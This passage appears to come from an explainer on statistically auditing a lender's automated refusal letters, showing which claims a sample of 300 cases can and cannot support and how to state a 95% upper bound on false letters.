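| Postcode affects some decisions. | Yes, if matched pairs differ more than repeated runs of the same file do. |
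| At most 1% of last year's letters fail the test. | Yes, with 95% confidence, after 300 cases without a failure. |
| One district's letters are no worse than the rest. | Only within a stated margin, and only with enough cases from that district. |
| Postcode never affects a decision. | No. After 300 pairs without a change, it could still affect up to 1% of decisions. |
| This applicant's letter is true. | No, unless the auditor tested this applicant's case. |
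| The lender singled nobody out. | No. |
| Next year's letters will be as accurate. | No. |

Finding a false explanation letter is stronger evidence than finding none. One false letter proves that the lender sends them, even if the lender can produce 299 true ones. A sample with no false letters can only put an upper limit on how common they are.

That upper limit is still useful, because before the audit nobody outside the lender knew whether 1% or 60% of its letters were false. Afterwards, an auditor could write: "We tested 300 refusals, drawn at random from the 50,000 that this model version made last year, and found no false letters. We are 95% confident that no more than 1% of the letters would fail our test."
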